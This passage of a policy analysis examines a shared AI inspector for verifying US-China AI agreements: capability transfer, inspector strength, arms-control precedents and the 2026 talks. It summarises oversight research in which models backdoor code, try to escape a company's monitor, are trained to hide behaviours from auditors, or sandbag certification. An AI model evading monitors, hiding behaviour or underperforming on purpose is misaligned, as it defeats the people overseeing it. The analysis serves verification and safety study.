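| Examining the inspector's weights and training record before use | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Copying the leading party's weights or code through the answers | Left open | Left open | Closed, if every answer takes the same time |
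| Learning a short secret, or that a method works | Left open | Left open | Narrowed |
| Carrying secrets from one audit into the next | Left open | Closed | Narrowed |
| Training a model on the inspector's written answers | Left open | Left open | Closed, if the inspected party gets no log |
| Training a model on verdicts | Left open | Left open | Closed, if trials and practice audits count towards the budget |
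| Finding faults in the lagging party's own systems | Left open | Left open | Narrowed |
| Seeing the inspector's prompts and test tasks | Narrowed | Left open | Left open |
| Learning from joint construction and from disputes over verdicts | Left open | Left open | Left open |

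## How strong the inspector must be and how strong each side will let it be

No enclave or query budget fully protects the inspector's weights, so the two sides must also decide how capable a model to put at risk. Nobody has measured how capable the inspector must be for either side to find an audit worth having, or how capable it can be before either side refuses it. But researchers have tested how well weaker models oversee stronger ones.

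### A weaker model against a stronger one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

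p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard 100 points behind wins about 36% of games, one 200 points behind wins 24%, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Each model had a general rating from a public leaderboard on which people compare models' answers. It also had separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. A Guard with a much lower general rating than its opponent can still do well in a game that favours Guards, so Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with general ability.

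The researchers used four games. In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one secret enemy by talking and voting. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a program so that it passes its usual tests but fails on an input Houdini chose, and the Guard reviews the code for anything hidden. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeded.

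For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from the fitted lines for a procedure called nested oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. They used the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success. Because a single step was among the options, the same fitted lines imply that an inspector checking the leading party's model directly could do no better than these rates and might do worse.

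Nested oversight would also worsen the transfer problem. If four equal steps covered a gap of 400 points, the last checker would be only 100 points below the model under inspection. The two sides would then have a trusted inspector almost as strong as the leading party's best system, and the lagging party would gain a great deal by copying it.

Backdoor Code is the game most like an inspection of training code, and it was the only one in which extra general ability helped Houdini more than the Guard. But the stronger Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked. Guards were no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it. This is mildly reassuring, though the programs were short and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

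### Other things that affect an audit

General ability seems to help an auditor, but less than one might expect. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) compared nine models as auditors of research records, some of them sabotaged. More capable models tended to be better at telling sabotaged records from clean ones, with a correlation of 0.59. If the relationship is linear, general capability accounts for about a third of the variation between auditors (0.59² ≈ 0.35). The paper cautions that nine related models cannot establish a general rule.

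Some of the nine were fairly good at identifying how a record had been sabotaged but bad at judging which records were suspicious. An inspector like this could explain well how a party might cheat but still be unreliable at judging whether it had.

How strong the inspector must be also depends on how the developer trained the inspected model. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some models were much harder to audit than others, depending on how their builders had implanted the behaviour and trained the model to conceal it. Differences in general capability can explain little of this, because the main results all came from versions of a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The two sides therefore could not set the floor just as a fixed distance behind the leading party's best model, since a model trained to resist audits might need a much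 stronger inspector than an equally advanced model without that training.

Two auditors can also reach different conclusions about the same model. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a program in which an auditor model invents a situation to provoke bad behaviour and other models score the result from 1 to 10. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audit Grok 4.5 and the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash. One test looked for cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The two targets averaged 4.8 and 3.9 when Grok 4.5 was the auditor, but both scored near the bottom of the scale when GPT-5.6 Sol was.

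The scores also depended heavily on what the auditor was given to read. When Slater and colleagues gave the Grok auditor a real program to draw on, the averages of 4.8 and 3.9 fell to 1.3 and 1.8. When they gave the auditors a short summary of a related test, the scores rose. Rival states could therefore argue as much over what the inspector reads as over which model to use.

When Slater and colleagues tested whether a model would follow harmful instructions, many of their requests to GPT-5.6 Sol were refused and flagged as a possible cybersecurity risk. An inspector adapted from a commercial model could likewise refuse to do its job. The supplier could remove the safeguards, but a stolen copy would then be more dangerous.

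An auditor can also be too strong to measure safety well. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, wanted to help a Norwegian public agency choose the safest of several models. An auditor model questioned each candidate, and a judge model graded the conversation. They tried auditors and judges of five sizes, from four billion parameters to GPT-5. The weakest auditors did not put enough pressure on the candidates. The strongest made even the safe models fail, so the candidates' scores bunched together at the bottom and no longer showed which models were safer. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the auditor should match the capability range of the models it tests.

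Larger judges graded better only up to a point. The smallest judge passed, or marked as minor, 44% of the failures that GPT-5 rated as serious. The judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters each did so for about 10%. GPT-5's own repeat ratings differed from its earlier ones in about 4% of such cases.

This objection applies less to an inspector looking for violations than to a tool for ranking models, because the inspector should test models hard. But many agreements would set a pass mark, such as a limit on how much a model may help with making a weapon, and the same model might pass one inspector and fail a stronger one. The two sides would have to agree on the inspector and the pass mark together, and reconsider the mark whenever they replaced the inspector.

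### From games to inspections

The games may make an inspector's job look harder than it would be. A Guard sees only what the players write, but a treaty inspector could examine weights, training code and records that the inspected party had committed to in advance. Some treaty questions are also fairly simple. Engels and colleagues expect ratings to level off once players have mastered a game, as with noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. They saw this in a counting game once models had found the winning strategy. Checking that declared training runs stayed under a computing limit is mostly arithmetic, so a weaker inspector might do it about as well as a stronger one. Finding an ability that a model has learned to hide is more open-ended, and extra strength may keep helping.

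In other ways, the experiments were too easy for the Guard. The cheats were models that had simply been told to cheat, and they had not practised against the Guard, as a state with its own copy of the inspector could. A 400-point gap on a leaderboard also does not convert into a number of months between two countries' best models. The experiments support the view that a large gap is dangerous for difficult questions, but they do not establish how small the gap has to be.

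A low detection rate may still be enough to deter cheating. If an inspector had a 10% chance of catching each violation, it would catch at least one of 20 independent violations 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). But a cheat who found a trick that worked would probably use it every time, so the 20 violations would not be independent.

The minimum strength of the inspector also depends on how much doubt a government will tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963. Earthquakes can look like underground explosions, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev offered three. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments rather than technical findings. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

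### The ceiling, in months of progress

For the leading party, the ceiling depends on how much the lagging party would gain by capturing the inspector, which means getting its weights or something about as useful. The average transfer by this route is at most

T = q × max(0, I − max(C, L))

Here I is the inspector level, C is the common level, L is the level of the lagging party's own best model, and q is the chance of capture.

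Suppose we measure all these levels in months of progress. The leading party's best model is at 24, and a model at 22 is as good as the leading party's best was two months ago. The common level is 18, and the lagging party's own best model is at 17. An inspector at 18 transfers nothing, even if the lagging party openly copies it. An inspector at 22 is four months better than anything the lagging party can use, so if the chance of capture is one in four, the average transfer is one month.

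In practice, the lagging party would gain either nothing or four months. Since it can already use a model at 18, a gain of four months would cut the leading party's advantage from six months to two. A cautious leader might set its ceiling by this worst case and mostly ignore the odds. If the lagging party received the weights to examine them for backdoors, it would be certain to gain the full four months without stealing anything.

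The formula leaves out leaks of the leading party's secrets and any know-how its engineers pass on. Both could occur with an inspector at any level. It also assumes that the leading party knows how good its rival's models are. If the lagging party had secretly reached 20, it would gain only two months from an inspector at 22. By hiding its progress, it would lead its rival to overestimate the transfer and insist on a weaker inspector.

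If the leading party accepts an average transfer of at most t months, its ceiling is max(C, L) + t/q. With t at half a month and q at one in four, the ceiling is 18 + 2 = 20. If the rule is hard to check, so that the inspector must be within three months of the leading party's best model, the floor is 21, which is above the ceiling, so no inspector level is acceptable. The table shows how this invented case changes with the circumstances, with t still at half a month.

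| Case | Common level | Chance of capture | Floor | Ceiling | Acceptable levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | 1 in 4 | 21 | 20 | None |
| Better protection against theft | 18 | 1 in 8 | 21 | 22 | 21 to 22 |
| A rule that is easier to check | 18 | 1 in 4 | 16 | 20 | 16 to 20 |
| Release of a better public model | 20 | 1 in 4 | 21 | 22 | 21 to 22 |
| Lagging party gets the weights to examine | 18 | Certain | 21 | 18.5 | None |

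These levels also change over time. Suppose the leading party and the best public models both advance by one month every month. After four months the common level is 22, and an unchanged inspector at 22 has nothing left to transfer. But the leading party's best model is then at 28, six months ahead of the inspector. A stronger replacement would fix this but give the lagging party something new to steal. If the two sides introduced four inspectors in a year, each with a one in four chance of capture, the lagging party would have a 68% chance of capturing at least one (1 − 0.75⁴).

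The two sides could use a strong inspector only where they need one. In the example, a public model at 18 is better than the lagging party's own best model, so it could probably audit that party adequately. The strong inspector would audit only the leading party and never run on the lagging party's premises. This would reduce the chance of theft considerably, but the lagging party would still have to trust a strong model that its rival built, and would ask to examine it. The chance of capture would then depend mostly on the terms of that examination.

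Each side will also limit how strong an inspector it accepts when it is the inspected party, because a stronger inspector can work out more from the same data. Daley points out that a series of seemingly harmless reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. The verifying party could also store the data and analyse it years later with better systems. He concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement". The inspected party may then restrict the data, which leaves its rival with more doubt and more reason to demand access.

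### The same problem in arms control

Political scientists have described a similar pair of limits for weapons treaties. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to avoid one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they rarely agree because inspections good enough to reassure one side often reveal too much about the other. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state that means to comply could ease that fear by letting its rival look wherever it likes.

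In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. During each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and then everyone can see the new weapons. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. A cheat therefore loses the benefits of the agreement with probability

λ + τ(1 − λ)

For example, if λ is 0.1, the chance of losing the benefits is 28% when τ is 0.2 and 82% when τ is 0.8. Better monitoring makes cheating less attractive, so there is a lowest value of τ that deters it. But monitoring may also help the watching state in a war by showing it where the other's forces are weak. Above some value of τ, the watching state would gain more from exploiting what it had learned than from keeping the agreement. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if the lowest value that deters cheating is below this upper limit. If inspections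 revealed nothing useful in a war, there would be no upper limit, and the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's model deals with what inspectors see. A shared AI inspector adds a risk that the model leaves out, because the inspected state could gain from capturing a capable AI, which is not usually true of a satellite or a visiting officer. The leading party therefore has reason to limit the inspector's strength both because of what the inspector could learn about it and because of what its rival could gain by capturing the inspector.

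A rival can badly misread a refusal to be inspected, as the United States did with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared that visits to his palaces and to the office in charge of his security would help the United States overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Similarly, a developer that refused a strong inspector might be protecting its training methods or concealing a violation, and its rival could not easily tell which.

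The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a more hopeful example. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round it proposed inspecting just one production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type but nothing about the design of other missiles. Inspectors would see much less but lose little of the information they needed. An AI inspection might do something similar with a rule that a public model can check, which would remove the need for a strong inspector.

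### A cap that rivals agreed on

The Treaty on Open Skies shows that rivals can agree to limit the quality of an inspection tool. It lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe military activity. The text (Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002) limits ground resolution, the smallest distance between two objects at which a sensor can still show them as separate. Resolution may be no finer than 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. Every sensor must also be commercially available to all members. The equivalent for an AI inspector would be a rule that it may not exceed the common level.

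The treaty also sets minimum standards for sensors. The observed country may insist on supplying the aircraft, which would let it fit poor equipment. If it supplies the aircraft, it must normally provide sensors of the highest permitted quality, and in any case radar with a resolution no worse than six metres. All members may take part in certifying the sensors. The observed country must also provide a calibration target on the ground, which the aircraft can fly over to check how well its sensors work.

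AI inspectors have no equally good calibration target. A camera's resolution is much the same over Russia as over Canada, but Slater and colleagues found that an auditor's results could change with the target and with a page of background text. A supplier could also train an inspector to perform worse during certification than afterwards. A cap based on a list of public models would be easier to enforce than one based on a test score, because anyone could compare the inspector's weights with the published ones.

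Fixed limits also become outdated. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US policy organisation, commercial satellites now offer 25-centimetre resolution, which is finer than the treaty allows for cameras. New sensor technology needs approval from the treaty's commission. Public AI models improve within months, rather than over years as satellite pictures do, so an AI agreement would need a cap that rose automatically with the best public model. The treaty's two largest rivals also left despite the agreed cap, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

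### How a smaller lead affects a race

Transfer is a disadvantage for the leading party, which wants to limit it. Transfer may also make the world more dangerous by narrowing the capability gap between the two rivals, but formal models of AI races give mixed results on whether a narrower gap increases the danger.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an early model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. In the model, several competitors each choose how much care to take, knowing that care slows them down. If one takes less care, the others have a reason to do the same. The further the strongest competitor is ahead of the second strongest, the more careful it can be and still win. Capability transfer through the inspector would shrink that lead.

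*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a model in which two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything). Racing in the model carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Here too, near-equal states are the most tempted to race, because a little corner-cutting could decide who wins. With a larger gap, the state in front may pause out of caution while the one behind races to catch up. If both fear an uncontrollable AI enough, both pause. Transfer is therefore most dangerous between rivals that are not very worried about catastrophe.

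*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle. In one possible outcome, the company behind always races, while the leader moves somewhat beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Capability transfer could end this pause early by helping the rival catch up, but this would not necessarily restart the race, because both companies pause if they are then level and not too far beyond what is safe.

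*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers how long a country has to respond if its rival secretly breaks an agreed pause. In the main example, the lagging country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. At first, 81% of its progress comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods, but diffusion fades as the gap closes. With as much computing power as the leader, the lagging country would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A stolen inspector would also leave less time to respond, because the lagging country would start from a higher level.

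On the other hand, a strong inspector might reduce the resources needed for monitoring, which helps an agreement last. Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a secret advance takes less and less time. In his example, the pause remains worth the resources spent on monitoring for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring takes half as many. These figures rest on assumptions about an imaginary scenario, and Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. His model therefore does not settle whether the benefit of less resource-intensive monitoring would outweigh the harm if the lagging party captured the inspector.

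The models also differ on whether rivals should know each other's progress, which an inspector would partly reveal. Roussel and colleagues summarise Armstrong's group as finding that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make competitors less careful. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest abilities for a while. The difference may come from whether competitors can react to what they learn. In the Armstrong group's model, each competitor chooses only once, so news that the race is close only encourages it to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they see, and openness lets one react before the other has built up a large lead. Rivals under a treaty could also react, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation.

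### Transfer as an inducement

The lagging party may need an incentive to sign. An agreement that slowed or froze development would tend to keep it in second place, and would also require it to admit a rival's inspector to its data centres. Access to a model better than its own could be part of that incentive. The leading party would then be giving up some of its advantage deliberately, and might accept a stronger inspector than it would if the capability could only leak by accident.

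Ronald Reagan tried something like this with missile defence. When he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev objected to the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Reagan offered to "share the benefits of strategic defense" and was willing to commit to this in a treaty that would also eliminate ballistic missiles. Gorbachev at first put off answering, but later said he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share oil-drilling or dairy equipment.

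Gorbachev had good reason to judge the promise by American export policy. A leading party that restricted sales of advanced chips and blocked its rival from using its best models would meet the same disbelief if it promised to share a strong inspector. It could prove it was serious by handing over the model before the lagging party had to give anything up, but the lagging party could then keep the model and leave the agreement. If the leading party instead ran the inspector at a site it controlled and let the lagging party use it there, the leading party could withdraw access after a violation. The lagging party would then depend on the leading party's goodwill, which Gorbachev was unwilling to do.

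The two sides could also choose how much capability to transfer by choosing when to hand over the weights. In the worked example, the lagging party would gain four months if it received the weights of an inspector at 22 on the day the inspector came into service. If the leading party handed them over two months later, the common level would have risen to 20, and the lagging party would gain only two months. A schedule of such handovers would give the lagging party a reason to stay in the agreement, since it would lose the next model if it left. It would also reduce the incentive for theft, because a thief would get the weights only two months early.

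No schedule will attract a leading party that does not want an agreement. Daley argues that two rivals may accept monitoring if each wants warning of what the other is doing and neither expects a small lead to last. But a large enough lead might bring a lasting and decisive advantage, and a leader that expected this would lose by warning its rival. It would refuse even an inspector at 18 that transferred nothing, because the verdicts would help its rival react in time.

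This argument applies most strongly to a leader that is sure it will win and can control what it builds. Roussel and colleagues find that even when the winner takes everything, pausing can be rational for both states if an uncontrolled AI would be harmful enough. They also find that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable makes a pause rational in more cases, since neither state can be confident of gaining from a race. A leader may therefore be easier to persuade while it is still unsure how much its lead is worth.

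## What the United States and China could accept now

To apply the worked example to the United States (the leading party) and China (the lagging party), one must know how far the best model China can already download is behind the best American model. Nobody can measure this exactly, because American companies do not release some of their strongest models. Public evidence suggests a gap of roughly nine months, compared with six in the example.

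### Where the common level is

In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Moonshot has since beaten that average on at least one measure. Its Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard less than four months after Fable 5's release on June 9. But if the US agencies are right that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable 5's answers, the lag depends partly on China's access to American models and could widen if American companies closed off that access.

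The best models with published weights come from China. Chinese developers publish almost all their models as a way to embed them widely in technology at home and abroad, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, a downloadable model that it presents as an American alternative. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. The common level is therefore about the level of China's own best models, and an inspector at that level would give China no new capability.

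The American frontier is further ahead than public comparisons suggest, because they leave out unreleased models. On April 7, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology, came out nine weeks later. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September also came from an internal system. If unreleased models are typically two months ahead of released ones, an inspector at the common level would be about nine months behind the American frontier. Using the range that Epoch AI found, the gap would be between six and 16 months.

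A nine-month gap makes the invented case harder. With the American frontier at 24, the common level would be 15. If the United States accepted an average transfer of half a month and expected a one in four chance of capture, its ceiling would be 17. If the rules required an inspector within three months of the frontier, the floor would be 21. The United States would accept that inspector only if the chance of capture were no more than one in 12.

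The gap in computing capacity is much wider than the gap in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated that the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more power for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, not national totals, but it suggests that Chinese developers have got unusually good models out of their chips.

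### What limits an American offer

On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that even the licensed chips were not selling in September.

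An inspector that ran on H200s could probably work in a Chinese data centre under these rules. One that needed newer chips would require an exception from Washington, which is trying to stop Chinese companies from even renting such chips abroad.

American policy on models depends on whether the developer has published the weights. The United States does not restrict open models, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them. But the government can cut off access to a closed model. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. By mid-July, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

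The June order concerned access to the models, which is broader than possession of their weights. An inspector based on Mythos 5 might therefore need special permission even if it stayed in an American building and gave Chinese officials only verdicts. Letting Chinese experts examine its weights for backdoors would give them much more access.

Anthropic has also withheld Mythos from Chinese institutions. Its Project Glasswing lets about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and none of them is Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The industry analyst Paul Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the two governments should not even discuss it, though they think it might help Chinese institutions defend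 themselves against hackers.

The distillation cases have made an American concession even less likely, because the US agencies already accuse Chinese companies of taking what American companies would not give them. Bessent argues that keeping a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he says hackers use in cyberattacks. Trump has written that whoever wins AI wins. If he means this literally, the United States resembles the leader in Daley's argument, which expects a lasting advantage and has little reason to let a rival see how far ahead it is.

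American companies are less united behind a race than this suggests. Amodei has called for slower development at the frontier so that safety research can catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agree, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* reports that on July 28 leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing development. The paper is by Amodo, a hardware company that builds such tools and would benefit from the funding. A company that wants a slower race still has reason to guard its best model, so these companies' support does more to make an agreement likely than to raise the ceiling on what the United States would accept.

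### What China would object to

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A regulator that worries about a chip will worry at least as much about an American model reading the code in Chinese laboratories, particularly since nobody can yet show that a large model is free of backdoors.

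Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains the wider Chinese distrust in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong accepts that advanced models pose real risks in hacking, biology and chemistry, but objects that American institutions write most of the standards for judging American models, and that outsiders can see little of how those institutions reach decisions. Access to Mythos then follows political alliances more closely than safety records. Beijing sees tests built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Washington gets little reassurance from a Chinese safety pledge that outsiders cannot check.

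Dong thinks the two countries can cooperate before they rebuild trust, though many people conclude that trust must come first. Cold War arms control relied on earthquake sensors, satellites and inspections while the two sides still distrusted each other. The AI equivalents would include tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could show an outside party that an event took place without exposing weights or data, and third parties could repeat the safety tests. Dong wants these checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, since a model can change quickly and may behave differently when it recognises a test.

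Dong does not propose an AI inspector, and one scholar's essay is not government policy. But these conditions would rule out a secret American model as the inspector and better fit a public or joint one. The cryptographic part is easier for some claims than others. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a record, but not that the laboratory left nothing out of it. Dong acknowledges that political questions would remain, such as where to draw red lines and who supplies the test data.

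China also has reason to hide how little computing power it has. Epoch AI's estimate shows that outsiders can already learn something about a large site. An inspector inside would learn more, such as how many chips work, how often they sit idle and how well Huawei's products perform on long training runs. American officials could use this to judge which export controls were hurting most. For China, a full inventory of chips might therefore be a greater concession than a test of one finished model, even though the test would require a more capable inspector.

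If both countries stopped AI development tomorrow, China would remain behind. President Xi Jinping has asked for coordination on safety and for AI to stay under human control, but neither is a call for a halt. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that China would see pressure to restrict its open models as a hidden attempt to hold back its companies.

This complicates one of the few aims the two governments seem to share. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said they would work on keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors. Anyone, including a terrorist group, can download a model with published weights. A strict rule might require Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models, and the common level would fall steadily further behind both countries' frontiers. Such a rule would also end the supply of public models from which the two sides could most easily choose an inspector.

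### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start government talks on AI. The first exchange took place in September, during trade negotiations in New York, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to a Chinese state television report carried by 华尔街见闻 in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Both men are responsible for economic policy, so it will be hard to keep the AI talks separate from chip sales and tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander think that separation is necessary.

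Expectations for the Washington summit later that month were low. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks might be possible. On the morning of September 24, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too.

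At the summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments describing these in almost the same words, except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

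Neither side has publicly explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what a report would contain, as Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In mid-November, it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

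Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

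Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting despite new friction over chips. In public, Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

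Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a separate November session of the new dialogue.

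Verification does not appear in either government's published description of the dialogue, in Bessent's list of its topics or in the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting. If officials discussed it privately, they have not disclosed it. The two governments have little to verify at present, since exchanging views and reporting incidents do not limit what either country may build. The understanding on military decisions does set a limit, but an inspector could check it only by examining command systems, which are probably what each government would be least willing to open to inspection.

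The plan to share testing methods matters more for capability transfer, since Bucknall and colleagues thought joint work on evaluations was riskier than joint work on verification methods. The two governments could reduce the risk by discussing how to organise and report tests without sharing the prompts and tasks.

### Whether the talks should aim at limits

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to produce safety agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and thinks the two countries could still cooperate on safety. Because the controls would continue outside the agreements, the whole arrangement would restrict China more than the United States.

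The form of a limit also affects which side it restricts more. A halt to all training would preserve China's lag. If the two sides banned models more capable than the present American frontier, China could keep improving for about nine months before the ban affected it. A cap on the computing power used for one model would restrict American companies first, because they have far larger data centres. McGuire's approach best suits a halt, which is the limit China has the strongest reason to refuse.

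McGuire's approach would also need an inspector capable of understanding the newest American models, because China would want proof that the United States was keeping to its modest constraints. Yet someone who wants the largest possible lead will accept only a low ceiling on capability transfer. China would also want something in return for the heavier restrictions, perhaps access to a better model, but McGuire's position leaves little room for that.

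MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the dialogue should be a regular meeting of technical experts from both governments rather than a negotiation. The experts would compare how they test models and work to reduce a few risks, such as hacking, weapons of mass destruction and dangerous errors in critical infrastructure. Each side would adopt the safeguards it thought sensible, whatever the other side did. They cite a precedent from 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made his policy conditional on the other's.

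They also cite the failure of the May 2024 talks on AI in Geneva, where the United States sent a largely technical team, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Triolo suggests using the dialogue to agree on red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models, but they consider even this too ambitious for the next phase.

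For the next few months, their view seems more realistic than McGuire's. Nothing agreed in Washington or Shenzhen suggests that either president wants a binding limit, and the understanding on military decisions closely resembles the 2024 statement. But parallel action works only for safeguards that a country would adopt anyway. A state that stopped a profitable or militarily useful project would want to know that its rival had stopped too, and regular expert meetings could not confirm that.

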